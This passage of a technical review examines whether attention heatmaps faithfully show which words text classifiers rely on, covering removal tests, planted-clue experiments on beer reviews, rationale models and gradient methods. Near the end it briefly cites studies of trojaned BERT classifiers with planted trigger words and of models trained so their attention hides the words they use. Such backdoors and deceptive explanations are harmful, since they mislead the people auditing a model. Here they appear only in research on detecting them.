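Madsen and colleagues convert the difference into a score where 0 is no better than random masking and 100 means performance collapsed at once. For a BiLSTM, attention scored 66.5 on the diabetes summaries, ahead of all three gradient-based methods, the best of which scored 57.4. On IMDb it scored 29.8, close to the best result of 32.5, but on SST it scored 15.7 against 37.8. They conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the model and the task.

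These results are more favorable to attention than Serrano and Smith's, but each round uses a new classifier, so the score describes a type of network rather than the specific one a developer wants to check. Words are also ranked again in each round, so attention can pick up a word it missed earlier. If the first heatmap showed "Posting" and the second, from a retrained classifier, showed "Host", attention would score well, even though a developer normally sees only the first heatmap.

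Masking words can also reveal labels to a retrained classifier. If researchers mask "bad" in negative reviews because it ranks highly there, the reviews that still contain "bad" are mostly positive, and the new classifier can learn this pattern. Madsen and colleagues note that such leaks make a ranking look less faithful than it is.

### Texts unlike the training data

Researchers retrain the classifier because a text with half its words missing is unlike the texts it learned from. Without retraining, a changed prediction may mean that the missing words were important, or that the classifier is responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the result then depends partly on the model's prior and the random seed, which are unrelated to the evidence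 in the text.

Replacing words with a mask does not solve this by itself. Developers use masks in the early training of BERT and similar models, but usually on only 12 or 15 per cent of the words, whereas removal tests may mask all of them. Models may also lose the ability to handle masks when developers train them further for classification.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) mask words during fine-tuning so that the classifier learns to handle masked text. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Researchers can then measure the effect of removing words without retraining the classifier, and use a statistical test to check whether the masked texts still resemble the data it was trained on. Developers must plan for this method before fine-tuning, because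 it cannot adapt an existing classifier to masks.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the idea to the main training of a language model with 8 billion parameters. They warn that replacing words with zeros, random words or an arbitrary mask shows how a model extrapolates rather than what the original words contributed.

### Removal results from 2025 and 2026

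In 2025, Eggen and colleagues tested attention scores in BERT classifiers. BERT adds a special marker to each text and uses the marker's final vector to choose the label. The attention scores in the table are the weights from this marker to each word, averaged over all of BERT's attention calculations. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, based on hiding the top 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and then sufficiency, based on keeping only those words.

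| Ranking | SST | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |
| Attention | 0.134, 0.221 | 0.133, 0.237 | 0.087, 0.208 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |

Attention is clearly better than chance, and the overall pattern resembles the one Serrano and Smith found six years earlier, even though these classifiers are transformers. The objection about unfamiliar texts also applies, since the classifiers had no special training on heavily masked text. Eggen and colleagues add that such measures use only the model's output, so they may undervalue what attention reveals about how a model passes information between words.

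In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied both measures to SHAP explanations of a classifier for human rights cases. They added a training term meant to reduce stereotyping. It changed neither accuracy nor fairness, but sufficiency became worse with all five random seeds. The same happened when they shuffled the word pairs the term relied on, so that it no longer related to stereotypes. A small change in training can therefore alter removal scores even when the classifier is just as accurate.

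## Planting article words as the only clue: a test with a known answer

Removal tests compare attention with other rankings because nobody knows which words a classifier relied on. Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which they did know. They made the words "a" and "the" the only evidence about a review's label, trained classifiers that could not be accurate without those words, and measured how much attention the words received. Classifiers' reliance on email headers motivated the study, but it did not look for headers in real messages.

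### Why ordinary data cannot provide the answer

A word can predict the label in a dataset without the classifier using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that "never" is associated with the contradiction label (odds ratio 2.86) in MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They point out that we cannot tell from this figure alone whether a classifier trained on MNLI relies on the word.

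To test whether a classifier relied on a suspected pattern, researchers had a language model edit each text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell. They confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT, but only six for RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same pairs. On film reviews, the procedure found no pattern that the classifiers relied on.

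Edits like these can show that a classifier uses a suspected word, but not what a faithful heatmap should look like, because the classifier normally uses other evidence too. If an email classifier relies on both "Posting" and "God", nobody can say whether the header word should have 20 or 80 per cent of the attention.

Planting a clue in the data doesn't solve this problem by itself. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier image experiment in which the background always matched the label, dog or bird. A network trained on those images could be accurate by using the background, the animal, or both. The experiment's designers had assumed that an accurate network must be using the background, but a heatmap that highlighted the dog might have been correct.

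### Random labels

Zhou and colleagues remove the competing evidence by changing the labels before they plant anything. With two labels, they keep each text's original label with probability r and switch it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original wording then has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

If r is 0.8, even a classifier that predicts every original label correctly will get a fifth of the new labels wrong. If r is 0.2, it can learn to give the opposite answer and again be right 80 per cent of the time. The article experiments used r = 0.5, where the wording contains no information about the new label and no classifier can be expected to do better than 50 per cent.

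The researchers then change certain words according to the new labels. These words are now the only part of the text connected with the label, so a classifier whose expected accuracy exceeds p* must be using them.

Luck is also very unlikely to explain accuracy well above 50 per cent. A classifier guessing on 1,000 test reviews has less than a one in a billion chance of getting at least 600 right. The classifiers in the article-word experiments got more than 970 right.

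Zhou and colleagues define the clue as every position that the alteration could affect under any label. In the first article experiment, this means all the articles in a review. A classifier could recognise a positive review because it contains "the" or because it does not contain "a", so this definition gives a heatmap credit for reflecting either strategy.

The argument proves that the articles as a group supply the evidence, but it does not establish which article mattered most in a particular review or at which word position the network picked up the information.

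### Attention share

To score a heatmap, Zhou and colleagues calculate what fraction of the total importance falls on a chosen set of words, F:

Attr%(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the words in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all the words)

Here sᵢ is the score that a method gives to word i. For attention, the formula adds up the weights on the chosen words. In the earlier example, "the film dragged", the word "the" had a weight of 0.09, so its attention share is 9 per cent. Uniform attention would give it 33 per cent.

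Zhou and colleagues require that a set of words containing everything the classifier uses should have a share close to 100 per cent. The share for words with no connection to the label should approach zero as the classifier becomes more accurate.

### When every article follows the label

The texts came from BeerAdvocate, a beer review website. Zhou and colleagues selected 12,000 reviews, using 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They gave each review a random label, positive or negative. In reviews labeled positive, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the", and in those labeled negative, they changed them all to "a".

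After this change, a review's label no longer depends on the reviewer's opinion of the beer. An enthusiastic review may be labeled negative, and anyone who knows the rule can tell the label from a single article word.

The BiLSTM with attention learned the rule and classified over 97 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Across 11 training runs, including this one, articles received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, so almost 90 per cent fell on words that had no connection with the label.

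The difference between 7.9 and 10.3 per cent is too small for a reader of the heatmap to see as a difference in colour. In a review of 100 words, uniform attention would give each word a weight of 0.01. At the average share of 10.3 per cent, a typical article would have a weight of about 0.013 and a typical other word slightly less than 0.01. The weights probably do reflect the clue slightly, since the excess is about three times its standard error (2.4 divided by the square root of 11 is 0.72).

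An average can hide a few words with very high attention weights, so the charts of individual reviews also matter. In these, the articles either did not stand out or stood out only from their immediate neighbours, while other parts of the review had higher peaks. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) cites similar recent findings that attention weights in recurrent encoders tend to spread over the text, which makes them unconvincing as explanations even to ordinary readers.

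### When only half of the articles follow the label

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues counted attention on any article as correct. In the second, they tested whether attention distinguishes articles that reveal the label from identical ones that do not.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a review of a beer from a grocery store. Its first half contains three articles, in "the beer", "a local grocery store" and "a sales event". The second half contains two, in "a particularly good one" and "the best". The procedure has four steps:

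1. Split the review at its midpoint.
2. Draw a random label for the review.
3. Change the articles in the first half to "a" or "the", depending on the label.
4. Choose "a" or "the" at random, without regard to the label, and change all the articles in the second half to that word.

Suppose the label requires "a" and the random choice in step 4 also produces "a". The review then contains "a beer" near the start and the odd phrase "one of a best" near the end, as in an example on a poster by Zhou and colleagues. All five articles are now "a", but only the first three reveal the label, because the last two would have been "the" half the time whatever the label.

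The researchers call this version CN, because the correlating articles come first and the non-correlating ones second. In the other version, NC, the articles in the first half are random and those in the second half correlate with the label.

A classifier that only noted which articles occur would be right about 75 per cent of the time. It would correctly classify the reviews whose two halves have the same article, but it would have to guess when the articles differ, which happens in half of the reviews. All the networks exceeded 97 per cent, so they must have learned which half of the review matters.

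For each group of words, the table gives its share of the text and its average share of attention over 11 training runs. The last column gives the standard deviation of the attention share, in percentage points.

| Version | Group of words | Share of the text | Average attention share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles follow the label | Articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| All articles follow the label | Other words | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
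| CN: first half follows the label | Articles that reveal the label | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| CN: first half follows the label | Articles that do not | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| CN: first half follows the label | Other words | 92.1% | 78.2% | 24.7 |
| NC: second half follows the label | Articles that reveal the label | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| NC: second half follows the label | Articles that do not | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |
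| NC: second half follows the label | Other words | 92.1% | 75.4% | 16.7 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the first CN network's attention fell only on the articles that revealed the label, as hoped. This pattern did not persist when they retrained the network.

The standard deviation of 25.7 points is larger than the average of 15.9 per cent. Since no share can be below zero, a few runs must have had very high shares while most had low ones. The paper does not list the runs separately, but one network with a share of about 93 per cent and ten with about 8 per cent would produce the published average and standard deviation. A developer who had trained only the first network would have concluded that attention exposes this kind of shortcut almost perfectly, while a developer who had trained one of the others would probably have seen very little sign of the shortcut in the attention weights.

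In the NC version, the articles that revealed the label received 12.0 per cent of the attention and the irrelevant ones received 12.6 per cent. The irrelevant articles were slightly more common, so both kinds had almost the same weight per word, about three times the uniform level. The attention layer had therefore learned to give articles extra weight, but no more to those that determined the prediction than to the rest.

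The standard deviations support this interpretation. The three shares add up to 100 per cent in every run, so a run with little attention on other words must have a lot on articles. If the two kinds of article varied independently, the share of other words would have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. The actual figure is 16.7, which implies that networks that gave more attention to the useful articles also tended to give more to the useless ones, with a correlation of about 0.8.

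Articles as a group received more attention in this experiment than in the first, at 21.8 per cent in CN and 24.6 per cent in NC. This may be because any article in the review revealed the label in the first task, so the network did not need to attend selectively. Selective attention may help more when only half of the articles count.

### Rationale models on the same reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested rationale models on the same reviews. These models consist of two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of the words, called the rationale, and a classifier then predicts the label from those words alone. Words outside the rationale cannot affect the classifier directly, unlike words with low attention weights in a BiLSTM.

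The researchers tested two versions. In one, the selector makes a yes-or-no choice about each word and learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In the other, continuous numbers replace these choices so that the ordinary training method works. They set a target for the proportion of words in the rationale and penalised the model during training for departing from it.

They measured precision, the proportion of selected words that reveal the label, and recall, the proportion of revealing words that the model selects. The best possible values depend on the target share of words to select. When all articles follow the label, a model that selects 7 per cent of the words can reach 100 per cent precision but at most 89 per cent recall. If it selects 15 per cent, it can reach 100 per cent recall but at most 53 per cent precision.

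The models classified over 97 per cent of reviews correctly with targets of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 per cent, and nearly all came close to the best possible precision and recall. The exception was the continuous version at the lowest target. It tended to select the first few words of each review, whatever they were, along with some articles.

This result is much better than the one from attention weights on the same data. Anyone reading a rationale made up almost entirely of "the" would see at once that the classifier was not judging the beer.

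The models did less well when only half of the articles followed the label. With targets from 3 to 9 per cent, almost all the words they selected were still articles, but some came from the half that didn't follow the label. The problem was worse with reinforcement learning. On one NC review, the model trained that way selected irrelevant articles and missed one that revealed the label, while the continuous model selected only the right ones.

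Zhou and colleagues consider irrelevant articles more misleading than other irrelevant words, because a reader would assume that the articles influenced the prediction. That criticism is fair if the aim is to understand the exact rule. But a rationale full of articles from both halves would still be a clear warning to someone who only wants to know whether the classifier has learned something absurd.

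Rationale models have other disadvantages. Developers have to build the classifier this way from the start, so the method cannot explain a BiLSTM that they have already trained. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selector can also create misleading clues. If it happens to select a full stop more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, the classifier can learn to treat a selected full stop as a sign of a positive review. Training can then reinforce this pattern in both networks, even though full stops are equally common in both kinds of review. In one example, which the researchers admit they picked for effect, the entire rationale for a positive verdict on a beer's appearance was a full stop.

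Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a selector to pick about 10 per cent of each beer review without regard to the label. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence of opinion. The first classifier had learned accidental patterns and did much worse on new reviews.

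If "the" or a full stop appears in a rationale, the classifier may therefore be using it, but the original dataset did not necessarily contain the shortcut. This ambiguity matters less in the article experiments because Zhou and colleagues planted the clue themselves.

### How much the attention result proves

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention "can hardly be interpreted as attribution" for understanding or debugging a model. They consider the debate settled, at least for the reviews they altered. The networks certainly relied on the articles, but in most runs the heatmaps would not have made this clear. The reach of the conclusion depends on several features of the test.

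Requiring articles to receive nearly 100 per cent of the attention is stricter than a useful heatmap needs. Putting all the weight on a single article would meet the requirement, but the network can classify correctly with far less attention on articles. Suppose the final layer scores the hidden states of articles at 30 or −30, depending on the label, and all others at 0. If articles receive 10 per cent of the attention, the weighted score is 3 or −3, which gives the correct label a probability of 95 per cent. The other 90 per cent adds nothing to the score and can stay on other words without changing the predicted label.

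A developer might also notice the reliance on articles when their share of the attention is well below 100 per cent. In a 100-word review, a single article with 10 per cent of the attention would have ten times the average weight and would be obvious in a heatmap. If eight articles split that 10 per cent equally, none would stand out. The total share is the same in both cases. The charts suggest that the second case was typical, but a count of how often an article had the highest weight in a review would have been better evidence.

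None of the five methods that Zhou and colleagues tested on images met the same requirement. They planted clues such as watermarks in photographs of birds, and no method, including LIME and SHAP, consistently gave the altered region close to 100 per cent of the importance. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. That is almost half of the distance from chance, which is 40 per cent, to a perfect score. The attention weights on articles covered less than 3 per cent of that distance, so attention did very badly even by a more lenient standard. The comparison is loose, since the networks and the clues were different.

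The researchers did not apply LIME, SHAP or gradients to the BiLSTM in the article experiments, so their results do not show whether another method would have found the articles in the same classifier.

Attention may also have been faithful in a narrower sense, because the hidden state at "beer" in a BiLSTM can contain information about the article before it. A high weight on "beer" may therefore select exactly the information the network needs. The experiment proves that the highlighted words, which are all a developer sees in a heatmap, were mostly not the ones that determined the label. It does not prove that the attention layer chose useless hidden states.

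In the second experiment, words other than articles might have had a legitimate use, because the network had to work out which half of the review an article was in. Some reviews begin with how the beer "pours" and end with an "overall" judgement, so these words could help locate an article. They could not have helped in this way in the first experiment, where position did not matter.

Zhou and colleagues also did not report how a network with uniform attention would perform. It would give articles exactly 7.9 per cent of the attention, close to their share in the trained networks in the first experiment. If it also classified 97 per cent of the reviews correctly, the attention layer would have been unnecessary, and Wiegreffe and Pinter would have set the dataset aside, as they did with the hockey and baseball messages. That would explain the result, but the heatmap would be no more useful,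 because a developer who receives a trained classifier will see weights on the words whether or not the network needed them.

Finally, articles differ from headers in both frequency and position. Articles are among the most common words in English, and one occurred about every 13 words in these reviews, so the BiLSTM was usually close to a clue. A header sits in one block at the top of a message, and some of its words rarely occur elsewhere. Attention might single out such a block more easily, or the BiLSTM might carry the information forward and leave the weight on later words. The CN version comes closest to a header's position because its clue is in the first half of the text, and its result varied enormously between training runs.

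Because the labels were random, article words were the only evidence the classifier could use. A real email classifier can also use the message's topic, so its attention is more likely to fall on topical words. If attention does not highlight a clue responsible for nearly every correct answer, there is little reason to trust it to highlight one that provides only part of the evidence.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before interpreting a real model, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method highlights it. For email, developers could assign random labels to real messages and plant an invented header line that matches the labels. The CN results suggest repeating the test with several random seeds, since a single successful run could be the exception.

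### Other tests with planted clues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a larger test on film reviews and possibly toxic Wikipedia comments. They compared gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and LIME, using both BiLSTM and BERT classifiers. They did not include attention weights, noting that earlier work had found attention to have weak predictive power.

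The researchers kept the original texts and labels and added 20 per cent more examples, in which invented tokens determined the label. This setup resembles a real shortcut more closely than fully random labels do, because the classifier also has to learn the genuine task. To confirm that it had learned the shortcut too, they tested it on texts whose labels depended only on the invented tokens. The BiLSTM and BERT classifiers trained with the added examples averaged over 99.9 per cent accuracy, while those trained on the original data got 50 per cent.

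In the simplest version, one token reveals the label by itself. In a harder version, that token counts only if a second invented token is also present. The table shows results for the IMDb film reviews. The score is the proportion of planted tokens ranked first when there is one, or in the top two when there are two.

| Method | BiLSTM, one token | BiLSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
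|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients (from a vector of zeros) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

All four methods almost always ranked the single planted token first in the BiLSTM, so a planted word can be found even with a recurrent encoder. But an invented token may be easier to detect than "the", so the same methods might still have failed on the beer reviews. Small choices also mattered. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length, the BiLSTM score for one token fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

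In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used grammatical gender as the clue. They made female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books, changing only gendered words such as "she" and "her", and trained classifiers to tell the versions apart. They scored each heatmap with the same calculation as attention share, and accepted heatmaps that highlight only some of the revealing words, because a classifier may need only some of them. Even so, most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder of the two datasets, in which only the words for the subject of the sentence changed.

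They compared eight methods, none of which used attention weights as the explanation. But one of their classifiers, a small network with a single attention layer, reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the easier dataset. Its attention weights would have allowed a direct comparison with the article experiments.

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, measured attention, but they planted meaningless words instead of words that revealed the label. They added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review. The attention layer could take the whole review into account but could place weight only on these tokens and the first five words of the review. Uniform attention would have given the four letters 44 per cent of the weight.

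When the network simply added up the weighted words, the letters received 68.3 per cent of the attention in positive reviews and 93.5 per cent in negative ones. In positive reviews, nearly all of that attention went to "A". In negative reviews, "A" received only 0.1 per cent and the other three letters received the rest of the letters' share. The attention layer's choice of letter encoded the label, so the heatmap did not show which words had determined that choice. With an encoder that takes word order into account, the letters' shares were 17.0 per cent in positive reviews and 85.2 per cent in negative ones.

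These figures are averages over ten runs on the training data. The design is unusual, and with only five real words available, training strongly favoured using the letters. The experiment shows that attention can favour words known to be uninformative, as it did with the irrelevant articles in the NC version, but not how common this is in ordinary classifiers.

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested the same scoring formula on collections of 250 items instead of texts. In one task, the items were images of handwritten digits, and the network had to decide whether a collection contained a 3. The network encoded each item separately, so information could not pass between items before the attention layer.

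They measured how well the attention weights separated relevant items from irrelevant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages for their nine tasks ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, so attention was usually informative. But it sometimes failed without any loss of accuracy. On one task, the best designs all reached 100 per cent accuracy in validation, yet repeated runs of a single design differed by as much as 0.74 on the attention scale. So the BiLSTM's mixing of words may not be the only cause of the large variation in the CN version.

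Haab and colleagues suggest averaging the attention of 20 networks, which removed the poor explanations in most of their tasks. Averaging would not have solved the problem in the NC version of the beer reviews, where the average attention over 11 networks was 12.0 per cent for the articles that mattered and 12.6 per cent for those that did not.

Planted words can attract attention in transformers. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied film-review classifiers in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. In 79 per cent of the classifiers with a planted trigger word, at least one attention head shifted from an emotional word to the trigger, compared with 10 per cent of ordinary classifiers. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) builds a detection method on similar changes in attention heads. But *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that developers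 can train a model so that its attention weights do not show the words it relies on.

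## Why attention can miss a word the classifier relies on

In the simplest beer-review task, a network could get the labels right only by using the articles, yet almost 90 per cent of the attention fell on other words. This can happen because a position's effect on the score depends on more than its attention weight, and because the hidden state at a position may carry information from a different word.

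### Attention is one factor in a contribution

With two labels, the final layer needs only one list of learned numbers, w, and a constant, k. It turns the weighted sum h into a score, and the classifier predicts the positive label if the score is above zero:

S = w · h + k

Writing out h as the weighted sum of the hidden states gives

S = a₁(w · h₁) + a₂(w · h₂) + … + aₙ(w · hₙ) + k

Position i therefore contributes aᵢ(w · hᵢ). The attention weight aᵢ is one factor. The other, w · hᵢ, is the score that the hidden state would get by itself, and an attention heatmap leaves it out. (The score splits up like this only if the final layer is linear, as it is in the BiLSTM design described earlier.)

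Suppose a text has two positions with attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, their own scores are 0.1 and 2.0, and k is zero. They contribute 0.07 and 0.60, so S is 0.67. A heatmap would colour the first position more than twice as strongly as the second, although the second contributes about 90 per cent of S.

A removal test can be confusing here. Zeroing the weight of 0.7 leaves all the attention on the other position, and S rises from 0.67 to 2.0. Zeroing the weight of 0.3 lowers S to 0.1. The heavily weighted position has the larger effect, but it was lowering the score. A test that records only the size of the change would rank it first, even though the other position makes the prediction positive.

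### What gradients and LIME add

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for the gradient and LIME explanations of a classifier with one layer of attention, which can have several heads. The vector at each position depends only on the word and its place in the text, so no information passes between words before the weighted sum.

Write sₜ for the score of position t by itself and s̄ for the average of these scores, weighted by attention. The gradient of S with respect to the embedding at position t is

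aₜ × [A + (sₜ − s̄)B]

A and B are lists of numbers that are the same for every word. A covers the effect of changing what the position adds to the sum, and B covers the effect of changing how much attention it gets. The whole expression is multiplied by aₜ, which explains why gradients and attention are correlated in simple classifiers. But A also includes the final layer's parameters, so the gradient depends on them while the attention weight does not.

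For LIME, the result is close to the contribution derived above:

LIME coefficient ≈ 1.5 × (aₜsₜ − a′ₜs′ₜ)

LIME replaces deleted words with a placeholder, and a′ₜ and s′ₜ are the attention weight and score the placeholder would have at that position. If the placeholder contributed nothing, the two positions in the example would have coefficients of about 0.1 and 0.9, the reverse of their order by attention. (The formula is an approximation for long texts, so this only illustrates it.)

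The proof assumes that every word is different and that the text is long but much shorter than the maximum the classifier accepts. It also assumes limits on the attention scores that make each word's share of attention shrink as the text grows. This excludes long texts in which one word gets most of the attention, which produce the most striking heatmaps. The formula still matched LIME's output well on film reviews with repeated words.

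In one film review, Lopardo and colleagues found that attention ranked "popular" highest, while none of the gradient methods or LIME did. All the methods gave "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that it counted against the film. They conclude that LIME and gradient methods offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their theorems support this conclusion for the factor w · hᵢ, which attention weights omit, but do not cover clues that move between words, because the design they studied does not allow such movement. For attention across many layers, they report results for only one review.

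### How training draws attention to predictive words

Training tends to correct badly placed attention. If bᵢ is the attention score of position i before softmax, a small increase in bᵢ changes S at the rate

aᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

In the two-position example, s̄ is 0.67. The rate is 0.3 × (2.0 − 0.67), or 0.40, for the less attended position and −0.40 for the other. If the correct label is positive, training will therefore move attention towards the less attended position, which supports that label.

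Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, followed this process for whole vocabularies. They call w · hᵢ the polarity score. Their main analysis assumes that there is no encoder. The attention score is then the dot product of a word's embedding with a query vector, divided by a scaling factor λ, and each word has the same polarity and attention scores wherever it occurs. The analysis also assumes that the two labels are balanced and that every word is either strongly tied to one label or neutral.

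Under these assumptions, words tied to a label should develop strongly positive or negative polarity scores and higher attention scores than neutral words. Sun and Lu found this pattern on SST, IMDb and the hockey and baseball messages with λ set to 10.

The pattern depends on λ. With λ at 100 on SST, words tied to the positive label had lower attention scores than neutral words. Accuracy hardly changed, at 81.2 per cent compared with 82.2, because the polarity scores had become large enough to determine the label. The attention scores were so close to zero that the weights were nearly equal. Attention can therefore fail to highlight the words a classifier uses, even when no information passes between words.

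High weights can mislead too, because they are relative to the rest of the text. In the text "is this progress", all the words had negative attention scores. "Progress" had the highest score and so received the most attention, although Sun and Lu had classed it as neutral.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a related result, also for a model without an encoder. For each word, they count its occurrences in positive texts, subtract those in negative texts, and divide by the total number of words in the dataset. After one training step, each word's embedding has shifted in proportion to this number. If they then train only the query vector, and it settles on a direction, attention selects every word that determines a label.

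The proof requires each text to contain exactly one word tied to a label, with all the others evenly split between the labels. Even then, attention may also select some irrelevant words unless a further condition holds. The proof also requires enormous embeddings. For a dataset of two texts with two words each, the stated bound is more than 10⁴⁴ numbers per word. The experiments are better evidence about real classifiers. On IMDb and Yelp reviews, words more closely tied to a label got higher attention scores. But Wu and colleagues had removed very common words first, so they did not test "a" and "the".

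Neither analysis depends on what a word means. "Posting" occurred in more than a fifth of the messages about Christianity and atheism, nearly always with the same label. A classifier without an encoder should therefore learn to attend to it just as it would to "waste" in film reviews, even though "posting" comes from a header and its meaning is unrelated to the label.

In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) describe the training of networks with LSTM encoders as two overlapping stages. At first, the attention weights are nearly equal, and the network learns which words occur with which labels. Attention then moves towards the positions that already indicate the correct label.

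To test this, they trained one network normally and another with uniform attention. For each hidden state in the second network, they calculated the probability it would give to the correct label if it had all the attention. They then checked whether the word with the most attention in the normal network ranked in the top 5 per cent by this measure. This was true for 65 per cent of newsgroup messages, 53 per cent of IMDb reviews, 39 per cent of AG News articles and 20 per cent of SST sentences. Chance would give 5 to 8 per cent. So what a network learns before its attention develops predicts a good deal about where the attention will go, though much less for short sentences.

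Attention can fail to develop if the model can't learn which input and output words go together in the early stage of training. Snell and colleagues trained a network to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in different orders. Every input word occurred with every output word, so counting which words appeared together couldn't show which ones matched, and some training runs failed. When each sequence used 40 words out of a possible 60, all 20 runs succeeded.

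This may help explain the beer reviews in which only the articles in the second half followed the label. Across both halves, about three quarters of the occurrences of "the" were in positive reviews. A count of words and labels cannot distinguish the useful occurrences in the second half from those in the first, and attention gave both almost the same weight per word. This explanation is tentative because the BiLSTM learned which half mattered and could have passed that information to the attention layer.

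Confidence may also stop attention from developing. In Sun and Lu's equations, each text's influence on training is multiplied by one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so at a probability of 0.99 the text has only a hundredth of its full influence. If a network becomes confident in the correct labels while its attention is still spread out, further training may do little to concentrate it.

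### When every position carries the clue

These accounts work best if a hidden state mainly describes its own word. A BiLSTM can break that link by mixing information from different words. Suppose it has spread a clue so evenly that w · hᵢ has the same value, c, at every position. The score is then

S = a₁c + a₂c + … + aₙc + k = c + k

because the attention weights sum to 1. No choice of weights can change the prediction. Training also has no reason to prefer one position to another, since sᵢ − s̄ is zero everywhere.

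A BiLSTM might recognise atheist messages by the word "Posting" and pass this information to every other position. If all the hidden states score 3 when the word is present and −3 when it is absent, and k is zero, then the probability of atheism for a message containing "Posting" is 0.95 whether most of the attention falls on that word, on "church" or on a comma. Zeroing the weight on "Posting" leaves this probability unchanged, but deleting the word and running the encoder again reverses the prediction.

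Colouring each word by its contribution, aᵢ(w · hᵢ), would not help, because every contribution would be 3aᵢ and the heatmap would look the same as before. Gradients and LIME can still find "Posting" if they measure the effect of the input word itself, because changing that word changes all the hidden states. That fits the finding that both methods almost always ranked a single planted token first in a BiLSTM.

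Snell and colleagues saw a clue move in this way. They generated sequences of 40 numbers, labeled positive if they contained the number 1 and negative otherwise, and trained a network with an LSTM encoder and uniform attention to classify them. Early in training, the hidden state at the 1 gave by far the strongest evidence for the positive label. After long training, the strongest evidence was at the last position, and the hidden state at the 1 was no more informative than average.

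Attention that followed the evidence would therefore have ended up on an irrelevant number at the end. Attention might miss a header at the top of an email in the same way. But this network could not adjust its attention, and an ordinary network might start attending to the clue before it had spread.

Tutek and Šnajder looked for mixing in trained classifiers by passing each hidden state through the final layer separately. In one SST sentence, most words produced nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, including words a reader would consider neutral. They suspect this happens only when the network is confident, because it did not happen in a sentence the network could not classify clearly.

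### Which results mixing would account for

Mixing is a good explanation for why replacing the weights often leaves a BiLSTM's prediction unchanged. It also fits two other results. Attention correlates more strongly with other importance scores when the encoder averages separate words, and Serrano and Smith found that recurrent classifiers kept their labels through more removals. The encoder seems to matter in all three cases, and Tutek and Šnajder found signs of mixing in several of the same datasets.

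The similarity of hidden states is less direct evidence. Mohankumar and colleagues measured it at 0.77 for the hockey and baseball messages, compared with 0.13 for vectors pointing in random directions. But two vectors can be similar overall and still differ along w, the only direction that affects the final score. Similar vectors also don't necessarily contain the same clue.

For the article words, mixing is still a conjecture. It would explain how the networks could be right more than 97 per cent of the time with so little attention on articles, and why attention varied so much between training runs. But Zhou and colleagues did not report the scores of individual hidden states, and their results also fit a network that keeps the clue at the articles and gives those positions such large scores that a tenth of the attention is enough.

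Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by setting the attention on every article to zero, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and measuring accuracy again. Accuracy would stay high if the BiLSTM had spread the clue to other words' hidden states, but would fall to about 50 per cent if the clue was only at the articles.

Haab and colleagues' networks encoded every item separately and still varied widely between training runs, so mixing can't be the whole explanation for unreliable attention. There is even less evidence about email headers, because no study appears to have reported attention weights for them.

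### Tying each hidden state to its own word

If mixing is the problem, one remedy is to keep each hidden state close to the word it stands for. Tutek and Šnajder add a penalty to the training objective:

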